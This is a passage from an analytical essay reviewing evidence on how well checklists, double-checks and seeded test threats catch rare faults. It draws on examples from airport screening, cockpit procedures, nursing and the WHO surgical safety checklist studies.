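In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues concluded that a shift of this kind explained the effect better than a loss of ability to tell targets from other objects. In that case searchers are behaving fairly sensibly if all mistakes count equally, but in an airport a missed bomb is far worse than a bag opened for nothing. In the model, the screener should keep her threshold at 1 only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An employer who wants that threshold has to accept a lot of false alarms, and a screener who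 gets complaints about delays will soon learn to stop fewer bags.

Newer work points to other causes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, at least when the objects move, people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before they act, not because they give up too early. These causes call for different remedies. A rest break might help a screener whose mind wanders, but it won't do much for one who wants more evidence before she stops a bag.

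*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards, not just students in laboratories. In the radiology study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's ordinary work. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when reading the same images in a session where half showed cancer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that real cancer screening and baggage checks have targets in well under 1% of cases.

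In undercover tests described in a 2015 news report, agents got 67 of 70 banned items past US airport checkpoints. Writers on the subject sometimes cite this result as evidence that screeners miss up to 95% of threats. The tests covered entire checkpoints, including body searches, and had no comparison with a period when threats were common, so they provide almost no evidence of how much the rarity of threats contributed to the misses.

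### Putting false threats into the search

The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly, having two people search together, and adding common targets in the hope of making searchers more alert to the rare ones. Only one remedy worked. The researchers interrupted the long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

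Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) tested a burst of frequent threats with feedback on 125 newly trained airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. Threats were rare in the first three blocks and the fifth. In the fourth, threats appeared in half the bags and the screeners received feedback. The screeners found more threats in the fourth block than in the first three, and they did better in the fifth than at the start. Since everyone did the blocks in the same order, some of this improvement could be due to practice.

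Many airports do something similar during normal work. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm, she learns that the threat was artificial, and if she lets the bag through, she learns that she missed one. This gives her some practice and feedback, and her employer an estimate of her detection rate. The 2013 experiment supports the idea, but its bursts, with targets in half the bags, are very different from an occasional false gun during a shift. A proper test would compare similar checkpoints with and without the software, using undercover agents to measure the difference.

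False threats may also help only with the threats they imitate. In Wolfe's experiments, adding common targets of one kind didn't help people find rare targets of another kind. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when people look for several kinds of target at once, the rarer a target is, the more often they miss it. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed data from a smartphone game about airport security. Players found about 92% of the banned items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, and results from a game may not carry over to professional screeners. Still, a screener who gets plenty of practice with false guns may not get better at noticing an unusual explosive. Testing a release review with seeded faults could have the same limitation.

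### A second person

Adding a second checker is a popular remedy, but it helps less than it would if people missed faults independently, because some faults are hard for everyone. Two people who each miss 30% of faults independently would together miss only 9%. Suppose instead that each person misses 5% of the easy faults and 55% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of both. Each still misses 30% on average, but together they miss 0.25% of the easy faults and about 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall, even if they never speak to each other. If the second person also relaxes because the first has already looked, they miss even more.

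Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested double-checking among emergency and intensive-care nurses. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, the researchers planted two medication errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Just over half of the nurses who checked alone noticed the wrong vial, compared with all of those who double-checked. For the wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. The sample was too small to rule out chance for the dose result, but the second check looks useful. Still, two-thirds of the double-checks missed the dose error. To notice it, nurses had to compare the dose with the patient's weight, whereas the drug's name is printed on the vial.

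The wider evidence is weaker. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals and found too little good evidence to say that it reduces medication errors compared with a single check. In many of the studies, it was unclear whether the second person had checked independently.

A second person seems to help least when both people rely on the same faulty source. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss the problem or follow the advice, even though other instruments showed the correct information. This is the kind of common-cause failure that the beta-factor model describes, but with people as the safeguards that fail together.

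### Following a checklist in a crisis

Checklists look considerably better when a rare emergency has already begun and people know roughly what it is than when people are searching for faults. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), by Arriaga and colleagues, begins by noting that cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in a large hospital but can be rare for any one clinician. Someone who last dealt with a crisis three years ago will probably forget a step.

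In one trial, operating-room teams from three hospitals handled crises in a simulated operating room. Each team used written checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest. Because each team served as its own comparison, an unusually good team couldn't distort the result much. According to Becker's ASC's *Study*, a trade report on the trial, 17 teams worked through 106 scenarios and missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

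This is a large difference, though the patient was a mannequin and the trial measured only whether people carried out the recommended steps. 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* adds that most of those steps belonged to nurses and anaesthetists, so the trial provides little evidence about surgeons. The teams also knew researchers were watching them. In a real crisis, someone first has to remember that the checklists exist and fetch them.

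Some of the crises involved one problem followed by another. The list in NEJM Clinician includes heavy bleeding followed by ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic heart rhythm that stops the heart from pumping) and low blood pressure followed by an unstable heart rate. The set had a checklist for each problem, so a team could turn from one page to the next. The trial didn't test a crisis that was missing from the set, or two simultaneous crises with conflicting treatments. Teams didn't always need a correct diagnosis, because some pages, such as the one for low blood pressure, started from a sign that can have many causes.

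Later trials seem to have tested only emergencies that the checklists covered. In one of the larger trials, Dryver and colleagues (2021) simulated crises such as severe allergic reactions and poisonings in hospital emergency departments. Teams carried out a median of 39% of the recommended actions without the checklists and 86% with them. No published trial appears to have tested whether having checklists helps teams, slows them down or leads them to treat the wrong problem in a crisis that the checklists don't cover.

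### When the right answer isn't on the list

In an experiment on diagnosis, Kämmer and colleagues (2021) gave 90 advanced medical students six computer-based patients each. Some students worked without a list. Others received a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, but for half of their patients the list omitted the correct diagnosis.

Students got 49% of the diagnoses right without a list, 75% with a list that included the correct diagnosis, and 43% with a list that left it out. With the incomplete list, they also spent about 80 seconds longer on each patient than with no list. The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that an incomplete list does harm. But there was no sign that reading seventeen wrong diagnoses helped students think of the correct one.

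A more general checklist could in principle avoid this problem, since a question such as "What else could this be?" applies to every disease. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) compared a general checklist, meant to counter biased thinking, with a list of possible diseases among 188 medical students in Japan. Only the list of diseases improved their diagnoses in difficult cases. Students may know too few diseases to answer a general question well, and experienced doctors might benefit more from a general checklist.

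If we take the averages from the 2021 experiment at face value, a list raises accuracy by 26 percentage points when it includes the right answer and lowers it by 6 when it doesn't. The list therefore improves overall accuracy if it includes the right answer more than about 19% of the time, which is easy to achieve for common diseases. A hospital could adopt the list and see its overall accuracy rise, yet do no better, or slightly worse, with diseases nobody thought to include.

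## Checklists in airline cockpits

Pilots began using checklists after an accident that a checklist could have prevented. In 1935, a crew demonstrating a new Boeing bomber to the US Army took off with the tail controls still locked, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. By the usual account, the Army's pilots decided that flying the bomber took too many steps to remember reliably, so they wrote the steps down.

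Half a century later, accident investigators were worried about crews who had a checklist and didn't use it properly. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed on takeoff from Detroit because its pilots had not extended the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed. The flaps were on a checklist that the pilots never ran. According to the trade publication AIN (2023), this crash and an Air New Orleans crash led the US National Transportation Safety Board to ask for research on checklists, and NASA then sponsored the 1990 field study by Degani and Wiener. They found pilots who ran several items together, skipped cross-checks, or never finished a checklist after an interruption. Some looked at a wrongly set switch and believed it was right. The study didn't measure how often these errors happened. Many airlines redesigned their checklists in response to it.

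### What an observer saw on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every deviation from written procedures, however trivial. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 314 involved operating the aircraft, 391 involved monitoring (keeping watch on the aircraft and the other pilot), and 194 involved checklists. The researchers call them deviations rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot who is listening to air traffic control may be right to make a routine callout late.

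The table shows the checklist deviations and how many of them anyone corrected.

| Checklist deviation | Seen | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used the confirming list as a to-do list | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Left out an item, or did it wrongly or incompletely | 42 | 6 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Didn't start the checklist | 13 | 10 |
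| Total | 194 | 28 |

Pilots usually noticed when the other pilot forgot a checklist altogether, but they hardly ever corrected a pilot who went through one incorrectly. This is a practical problem with ritual compliance, because a checklist can sound much the same to the other pilot whether or not the person answering has looked at the switches.

In the most common deviation, a pilot skips the setup normally done from memory and works only from the checklist, so the checklist no longer serves as a second check. At one airline, the setup before arrival includes turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressure and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeats only the first two, so a pilot who skips the setup doesn't scan the instruments. Dismukes and Berman think pilots sometimes do this to save time. One checklist also repeated nearly everything in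 the setup, so doing both may have seemed pointless.

They give several explanations for answering without looking. A pilot may remember setting the switch a moment ago, although the memory may really come from an earlier flight that day. Or he may glance at the switch and see what he expects to see, particularly if he is rushing. After thousands of repetitions, he may say "on" automatically, without realising he hasn't checked. Berman could see only which way the pilots' heads were turned, so he couldn't tell these cases apart, and the researchers admit their explanations are somewhat speculative.

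All of these explanations depend on the switch nearly always being set correctly. A pilot who doesn't look at it usually suffers no consequences, so the habit of looking can fade without anyone noticing. Baggage screeners similarly get little practice with real threats because those threats are rare.

On a Helios Airways flight in 2005, the cabin pressure system was set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight setup and again on two checklists. They then seem to have mistaken the cabin pressure alarm for a different warning, and they kept climbing until they passed out. All 121 people on board died. This was a compound failure, since the wrong setting would probably have been harmless if the pilots had caught it at any of these points.

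### How worrying are the numbers?

People corrected only 18% of all 899 deviations, including 11 that Berman pointed out, and 14% of the checklist deviations. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the other pilot's deviations, but first officers corrected only 12%, perhaps because it is awkward to challenge a captain. Dismukes and Berman call the overall result disquieting. They cite an earlier set of cockpit observations in which crews caught 36% of errors and a simulator study in which they caught 63%, though they suspect that those researchers recorded fewer trivial lapses.

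A pilot may have noticed a harmless deviation and let it pass, so the 18% isn't a detection rate for checklists. The results for wrongly configured aircraft systems are more relevant. People corrected 32 of 62 (52%), whether through a checklist, ordinary monitoring or luck. In some of the uncorrected cases, the item was on a checklist, so the crew had missed it twice.

Dismukes and Berman also stress how much the crews did right. One airline's ten checklists had 197 challenges and responses. The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be about 1.6% of these. Because pilots can get each one wrong in several ways, the researchers estimate that errors per opportunity were probably well under 1%. They traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Another 44 put the aircraft into an undesired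 state, such as the wrong speed, which the crew then had to correct.

This is good evidence that airline crews seldom skip checklist steps, but much weaker evidence that they find faults. Nearly all the switches were probably already in the right position when the pilots reached them, so a pilot could have given 197 correct answers without ever looking. To measure how well the checklist catches rare faults, researchers would need to introduce some deliberately.

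The study had other limitations. Only one observer was on each flight, so nobody could check his count, and he noticed more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best. The crews also knew that he was watching.

None of the 60 flights involved a sudden emergency either. In an earlier analysis of major airline accidents, Dismukes and his colleagues found that most happened when several errors and outside problems coincided by chance. The industry can build a barrier against each of these, but Dismukes and Berman call the number of possible combinations "astronomical". They recommend training pilots to recognise when problems are piling up and to back out early, which doesn't require anyone to predict the combination.

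### Emergencies with and without a good checklist

Pilots' own reports provide the closest thing to a comparison between emergencies that checklist designers had and hadn't prepared for. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched a US database of voluntary safety reports from January 1999 to July 2000 and found 107 reports of relevant situations, from failed engines to faulty warning lights. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, divided these reports into "textbook" emergencies and the rest.

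| | Textbook | Not textbook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Not handled well | 3 | 79 | 82 |
| Total | 22 | 85 | 107 |

Crews handled 86% of the textbook emergencies well but only 7% of the others. One pilot wrote that his first engine shutdown in 20 years felt as if he had done it a thousand times before.

This large gap cannot be credited to checklists. A textbook emergency, as the researchers use the term, generally involves a single malfunction that crews have practised thoroughly in a simulator and that has a good checklist. Any of these features could make the emergency easier to handle, and they tend to occur together because airlines train crews mainly for common malfunctions that have checklists. Simulated emergencies also tend to end when the crew finishes the checklist, with the fire out or the warning light off.

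Part of the gap also comes from the definitions. The researchers counted problems with the crew's checklists and other materials, as well as with the crew's response, when judging whether an emergency was handled well. A confusing checklist could therefore both keep an emergency out of the textbook column and put it in the "not handled well" row, even if the pilots did everything they could.

The reports were also unverified, and pilots usually send one in when something has gone badly. If they reported every emergency that went badly but only one in ten that went well, the real figures would be 190 out of 193 textbook emergencies handled well (98%) and 60 out of 139 others (43%). The gap would still be large, but crews would look far more capable in unfamiliar emergencies than they do in the reports. Emergencies rarely end in accidents, so "not handled well" doesn't mean that the aircraft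 crashed.

The individual reports are more useful for showing how a sound checklist can fail when conditions change. One crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and tried to use a checklist written only for flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot pointed out that the smoke checklist for the Boeing 757 required the crew to turn off two fans. This was fine in the air, but on the ground one of those fans was the main source of cooling for the electronics, so two conditions that were harmless separately could together make equipment overheat.

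### When the checklist is finished

Burian and Barshi also noticed that many pilots seemed to think "this flight is normal again" once they had completed the emergency checklist. These pilots had dealt with the broken system but not with how the fault would affect the rest of the flight. A hydraulic failure at cruising altitude may affect the flaps on approach and the brakes and steering after landing. In the researchers' example, a crew lost one hydraulic system, completed the procedure, consulted the company and continued to their destination.

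If this happens often, a checklist could make a compound failure more likely, because the crew stops looking for a second problem after fixing the first. But the researchers don't say how many pilots they mean, and they inferred the pilots' state of mind from short written accounts. The crew in their example also declared an emergency, which suggests they didn't consider the flight entirely normal. The finding is plausible and worth testing, but we can't tell from the reports how common the problem is.

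### Several alerts at once

A crew can use an emergency checklist only if they know which one they need. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian describes crews in simulators who saw a low oil pressure warning and ran the checklist for low oil pressure. The pressure was low because the engine had failed, so the crews were treating a symptom.

A single hidden fault can also produce confusing symptoms. Burian and colleagues describe a Boeing 757 that crashed in 1996 after a blocked tube gave false readings to the captain's airspeed indicator and the autopilot. The autopilot raised the nose while the engines dropped to very low power. The crew received seemingly contradictory warnings that they were flying too fast and that they were about to stall. They agreed that the backup airspeed display was right but never used it to fly the aircraft.

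A blocked airspeed sensor can set off many alerts, most of which have their own checklists, but the pilot needs the checklist for unreliable airspeed. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) examined 11 sets of checklists for five types of aircraft and found that few of the sets would have helped much with this problem, because only a few of the checklists for those alerts directed the pilot to the one for unreliable airspeed.

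Burian and colleagues think it may be impossible to write checklists for several unrelated failures at once. The handbooks in the 2014 study contained between 162 and 383 checklists each. Giving every pair of checklists its own page would add 13,041 pages to even the shortest handbook. Most pairs don't need a page, because a crew can run two checklists in turn, but someone has to notice when a step in one conflicts with the other failure.

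On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments went through the wing and damaged wiring, the fuel system and the hydraulics. Dozens of messages appeared on the cockpit displays, many with procedures to follow. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures.

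The procedures helped the pilots identify which systems still worked, but they also had to decide when not to follow a procedure. They chose not to transfer fuel to correct an imbalance because they didn't trust the damaged fuel system. When the aircraft's landing-distance software first produced no result, they revised the inputs and calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway left. Before the approach, they tested how the aircraft handled, and everyone survived.

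Every failure on the flight came from one burst engine, so this was a common-cause failure, and no single checklist covered all the damage. The crew coped partly because the aircraft could still fly, they had nearly two hours before landing, and there were five pilots in the cockpit, including two extra captains there for routine checks. Other crews have had much less time. Burian recounts that in 1988, after part of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737, the crew landed within 13 minutes and completed all or much of 17 checklists, mostly from memory. In 1998, the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell.

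### Electronic checklists

The Qantas crew already had an electronic system that displayed procedures automatically. In the more advanced systems, sensors detect a fault, the matching checklist appears, and completed items change colour, so the crew is less likely to choose the wrong page or lose their place. Some systems can also carry a postponed item forward to a later checklist, or sound a warning if the crew moves on to the next phase of flight with an unfinished checklist.

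These features should prevent many of the omissions that Berman saw. His study can't show how many, because only one of the 60 flights had an electronic checklist.

Checklists help less with an unforeseen combination of faults. When several checklists appear together, the crew depends on the software to put them in a sensible order, using rules that a programmer had to choose beforehand. Two of the three Airbus A320 handbooks that Burian studied listed about ten cases in which pilots should use a paper checklist instead of the electronic one, but only four of these cases appeared in both handbooks.

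The alert and the electronic checklist can also depend on the same sensor. If that sensor is wrong, as it was in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crew may get the wrong checklist or several that don't address the cause. Some faults have no alert. Between 13% and 36% of the checklists in Burian's sample were for conditions that the aircraft couldn't identify directly, including fuel leaks on most types. For these, a pilot still has to work out what has gone wrong, remember that a checklist exists and find it.

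## Checklists in surgery

An airline has so few accidents that it can't tell from its own record whether a new checklist has helped. Complications after surgery are much more common, so researchers can compare how many patients die or suffer harm before and after a hospital adopts a checklist.

Researchers have mostly studied the World Health Organization's (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist, which dates from 2008. Surgical teams use it for every operation, unlike the crisis checklists tested in simulated operating rooms. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three pauses.

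At the sign-in, before anaesthesia, the patient confirms their identity, the operation and the part of the body, and staff check for allergies, breathing problems and likely blood loss. At the time-out, before the first incision, team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and check that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any specimen has the right label.

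Most of these items cover steps that everyone knows are necessary. The time-out also includes a short discussion, closer to a hazard review, in which the surgeon mentions any critical or unexpected steps and the anaesthetist raises concerns about the particular patient.

### Deaths and complications

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014),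 in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The province's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

| Study | Deaths | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) | Complications | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
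|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | 11.0% to 7.0% | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.3) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 1.6% to 1.0% | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.3) | 19.9% to 12.4% | 7.5 (5.5 to 9.5) |
| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% to 0.65% | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.19) |

The intervals for the eight hospitals and for Ontario are rough calculations from the published rates. The Norwegian death rate after the change covers only patients whose teams used all three parts of the checklist. Among these patients, complications fell further, to 11.5%.

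The eight-hospital study has the weakest design, because it had no comparison hospitals and the staff knew that researchers were studying them. Its results also leave unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients, which plausibly explains why infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff performed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Perhaps the checklist's introductions and discussions helped, though the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them, or perhaps something other than the checklist improved.

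The Norwegian trial is stronger, because each specialty started using the checklist at a randomly assigned time. Still, orthopaedic patients had relatively few complications, and their operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist but 55% of those in which teams used it fully. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still 1.95 times as high without the checklist (95% interval 1.59 to 2.40). That interval is probably too narrow, because there were only five specialties and the researchers did not allow for the fact that patients in the same specialty tend to resemble each other. Urinary infections halved, which is odd because the WHO list has no item about urinary catheters.

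The trial did not establish that the checklist saves lives. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller hospital but only from 1.4% to 1.3% at the larger one, and the overall change could easily be due to chance.

Pooling more studies hasn't settled whether surgical checklists reduce deaths and complications. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. All three found fewer deaths and complications, but he rated confidence in their results as critically low, and most of the studies they combined were observational. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, summarises a review of 25 studies in which complications fell in poorer settings but apparently not in developed countries. In several of those studies, deaths fell but complications didn't, although a checklist that saves lives by preventing complications should reduce both.

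### Why Ontario saw so little change

The Ontario study could have missed a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. The study would have needed about 290,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

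However, Ontario's figures rule out effects as large as those reported earlier, so Urbach and colleagues are right that a lack of statistical power can't explain why they didn't find them. They cite a 2012 meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies in which the checklist cut the risk of death by 43% (95% interval 24% to 58%) and the risk of complications by 37% (33% to 42%).

Many hospitals may have said they adopted the checklist without really using it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, and nearly all of the large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100%. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, doubted such numbers in an editorial accompanying the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province also did not require formal team training.

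Results from a Dutch hospital support Leape less than they first seem to. Staff there completed the checklist fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when staff completed it, about the same when they completed only part of it, and 57% higher when they didn't use it. But as Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, teams there used the checklist less in emergencies and with sicker patients, who were more likely to die anyway.

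A rough calculation suggests that adopting the checklist only on paper doesn't fully explain Ontario's smaller improvements. Suppose the checklist works as well as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, but Ontario's teams really used it in only some operations. Deaths fell by 47% in the eight hospitals and 8% in Ontario, which would imply that Ontario's teams used it in about 18% of operations. Complications fell by 36% and 1%, which would imply that they used it in only 3%. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but 3% is hard to believe when nearly every hospital ran some kind of training. A fall in complications may not have shown up in the administrative records the researchers used.

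The earlier studies may also have overstated the checklist's effect. People often work more carefully when they know they are being watched, and hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very successful.

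The Ontario result is therefore good evidence about a policy of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, but weaker evidence about what happens when a team uses the checklist properly.

### Recorded and observed use

Researchers have to watch surgical teams to find out how they use the checklist. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) compared hospital records with observations of 142 operations on children. The records showed that staff had completed the checks before the incision every time, but the observers found that no team covered every item and that the average team covered about four of 13. Biffl and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Pickering and colleagues (2013), who watched 294 operations at five British hospitals. Audits there indicated that teams used the checklist in 95% of cases, but the observers saw active participation in 73% and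 heard the team communicate all the information in 55%.

Biffl and colleagues collected observations of 854 operations at ten hospitals in Colorado, where over 90% of hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. The observers were usually operating-room staff and took notes discreetly, so the teams had less reason to behave better than usual. The table shows how often teams covered various items before the incision.

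| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| Confirm the patient and procedure | 95–99% |
| Confirm the site | 91% |
| Stop other activity | 77% |
| Consider protection against blood clots | 65% |
| Consider the risk of the patient getting too cold | 48% |
| Discuss the anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Display essential images | 36% |
| Introduce team members | 30% |
| Consider the need for beta blockers (a heart drug) | 23% |
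| Discuss expected blood loss | 19% |
| Discuss how long the operation will take | 16% |

Teams nearly always confirmed the basic facts, but they often skipped the discussion. This matters for compound failures, because the discussion gives people a chance to notice a combination of risks that isn't on the list. For example, the surgeon might say the operation will take longer than usual, and the anaesthetist might then mention that the patient bleeds easily.

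Some omissions may have been sensible. People who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and a surgeon may have little to say about blood loss before a routine hernia repair. The observers didn't record how complicated each operation was, so the study doesn't show which omissions were careless. But they reported that most of the team paid no attention in 9% of cases and that the team treated the checklist as a formality in 4%.

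In Swiss studies, the reported rate of checklist use depends on what counts as use. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) covers 8,622 operations at 12 hospitals. On average, the hospitals recorded each of the checklist's three pauses in 91% of operations, but a pause counted even if staff had completed only one item. Staff recorded all three pauses in 79% of operations, and a complete sign-out in 71%. The hospitals collected these figures themselves, without outside checks.

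Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, report what trained observers saw during these pauses at a university hospital in Basel. The observers were plainly visible, and staff remarked on them in about a fifth of all the observations. Teams covered nearly every item in 72 time-outs, but they carried out only seven of 32 sign-outs correctly and confirmed the count of instruments, sponges and needles in only five of the 32. Usually someone essential had already left the room or was busy with another task. The nurses may still have counted everything in the other 27 operations without announcing it.

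There is less evidence about how use changes over time. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) found completed forms for 83% of operations under general anaesthesia at a hospital in Addis Ababa one month after the launch. By the end of the study, about eight months after the launch, this had fallen below 20%, although all 16 staff who answered a questionnaire after the first month had said that the checklist improved communication and safety. Volunteers had helped the teams use it for the first two weeks, and their placements covered the period up to the first evaluation, so support may have faded along with use. The study covered one department in one hospital, and a missing form doesn't show whether the team also skipped the conversation.

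Few researchers have studied the connection between how teams use the checklist and their patients' outcomes. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, reports that literature on how teams complete the checklist is scarce.

### The list or the authority behind it

In the mid-2000s, intensive-care units in Michigan used a short checklist to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The steps were to wash hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that in 103 units the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after about a year and a half.

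The Michigan units combined the checklist with several other changes. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The units also kept the supplies for inserting a line together on one cart, received regular reports of their own infection rates, and worked with hospital leaders on a wider safety programme. Journalists often described the programme as a simple list that saved lives. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods, Goeschel and Pronovost, 2009) disputed that account, even though Pronovost had led the programme, and argued that it is a mistake to expect a technical solution such as a checklist to solve a social problem.

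This explanation of how the list could have worked seems reasonable. Doctors already knew to wash their hands, so a reminder from someone who could stop the procedure was probably more effective than a reminder alone. In the database example, "backup: not completed" does little good if the engineer who reads it cannot delay the launch.

But the Michigan units adopted the whole programme at once, so their results can't show that authority and culture mattered more than the list. To separate the effects, researchers would need to give some units the list, some the authority to stop a procedure, some both and some neither. The programme also had no control group. When England tried a similar programme, Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days in adult units. Rates were also falling in units that had not yet joined, and the researchers concluded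 that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Some of the fall in Michigan may also have been part of a wider trend, in which case the list and the culture both had less effect than they have been credited with.

The surgical studies are consistent with the argument that a checklist needs support, though they don't prove it. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large effects either included extensive team training or used a much longer checklist covering care from before surgery to discharge.

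### Wrong-site surgery and retained instruments

The three main outcome studies counted fairly common complications, such as infections, pneumonia and heavy bleeding, and many of the steps that prevent them are well known. None of the studies counted operations on the wrong part of the body or instruments left inside patients. A retained sponge might be recorded as an infection or a second operation, but nobody could tell it apart from other infections or repeat operations in the figures.

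Wrong-site surgery is an example of a rare failure. Kwaan and colleagues (2006) found 25 cases in about 2.8 million operations outside the spine, or one in 113,000. At that rate, about one case would be expected in the Ontario study's entire pre-checklist period.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that a checklist has halved the rate of some event, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the event happens in a fraction *p* of operations, the number they need in each period is about

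*n* = 7.84 × (*p* + *p*/2) / (*p*/2)² ≈ 47/*p*

A study of wrong-site surgery would need 5.3 million operations before the checklist and as many after it. At the pace of the Ontario study, each period would last 12 years, and many other things about surgery would change in that time.

Retained objects are easier to study. Gawande and colleagues (2003) estimated that they occur in one in 8,800 to one in 18,800 inpatient operations. At a rate of one in 10,000, researchers would need 470,000 operations both before and after the change, or about 13 months of Ontario's operations each time. A province or a large hospital system could do this if its records captured the cases reliably.

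The US Veterans Health Administration has come closest to measuring rare surgical failures over time. It trained surgical teams to communicate better and to hold briefings guided by checklists. Neily and colleagues (2011) found that reports of incorrect procedures, such as operations on the wrong patient or site, fell from 3.21 a month in an earlier period to 2.4, while reports of close calls rose from 1.97 to 3.24. Teams may have caught more mistakes in time or become more willing to report them. The study doesn't isolate the checklist's effect, because it had no control group and the training included much more than a checklist.

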